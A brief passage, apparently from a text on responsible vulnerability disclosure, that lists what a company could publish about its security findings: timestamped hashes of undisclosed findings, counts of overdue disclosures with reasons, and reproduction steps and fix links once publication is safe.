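- a hash of each undisclosed finding, with a date recorded by someone outside the company
- the number of findings past their disclosure deadline and the reason for each delay
- reproduction steps and links to the fix and any public advisory, once publication is safe
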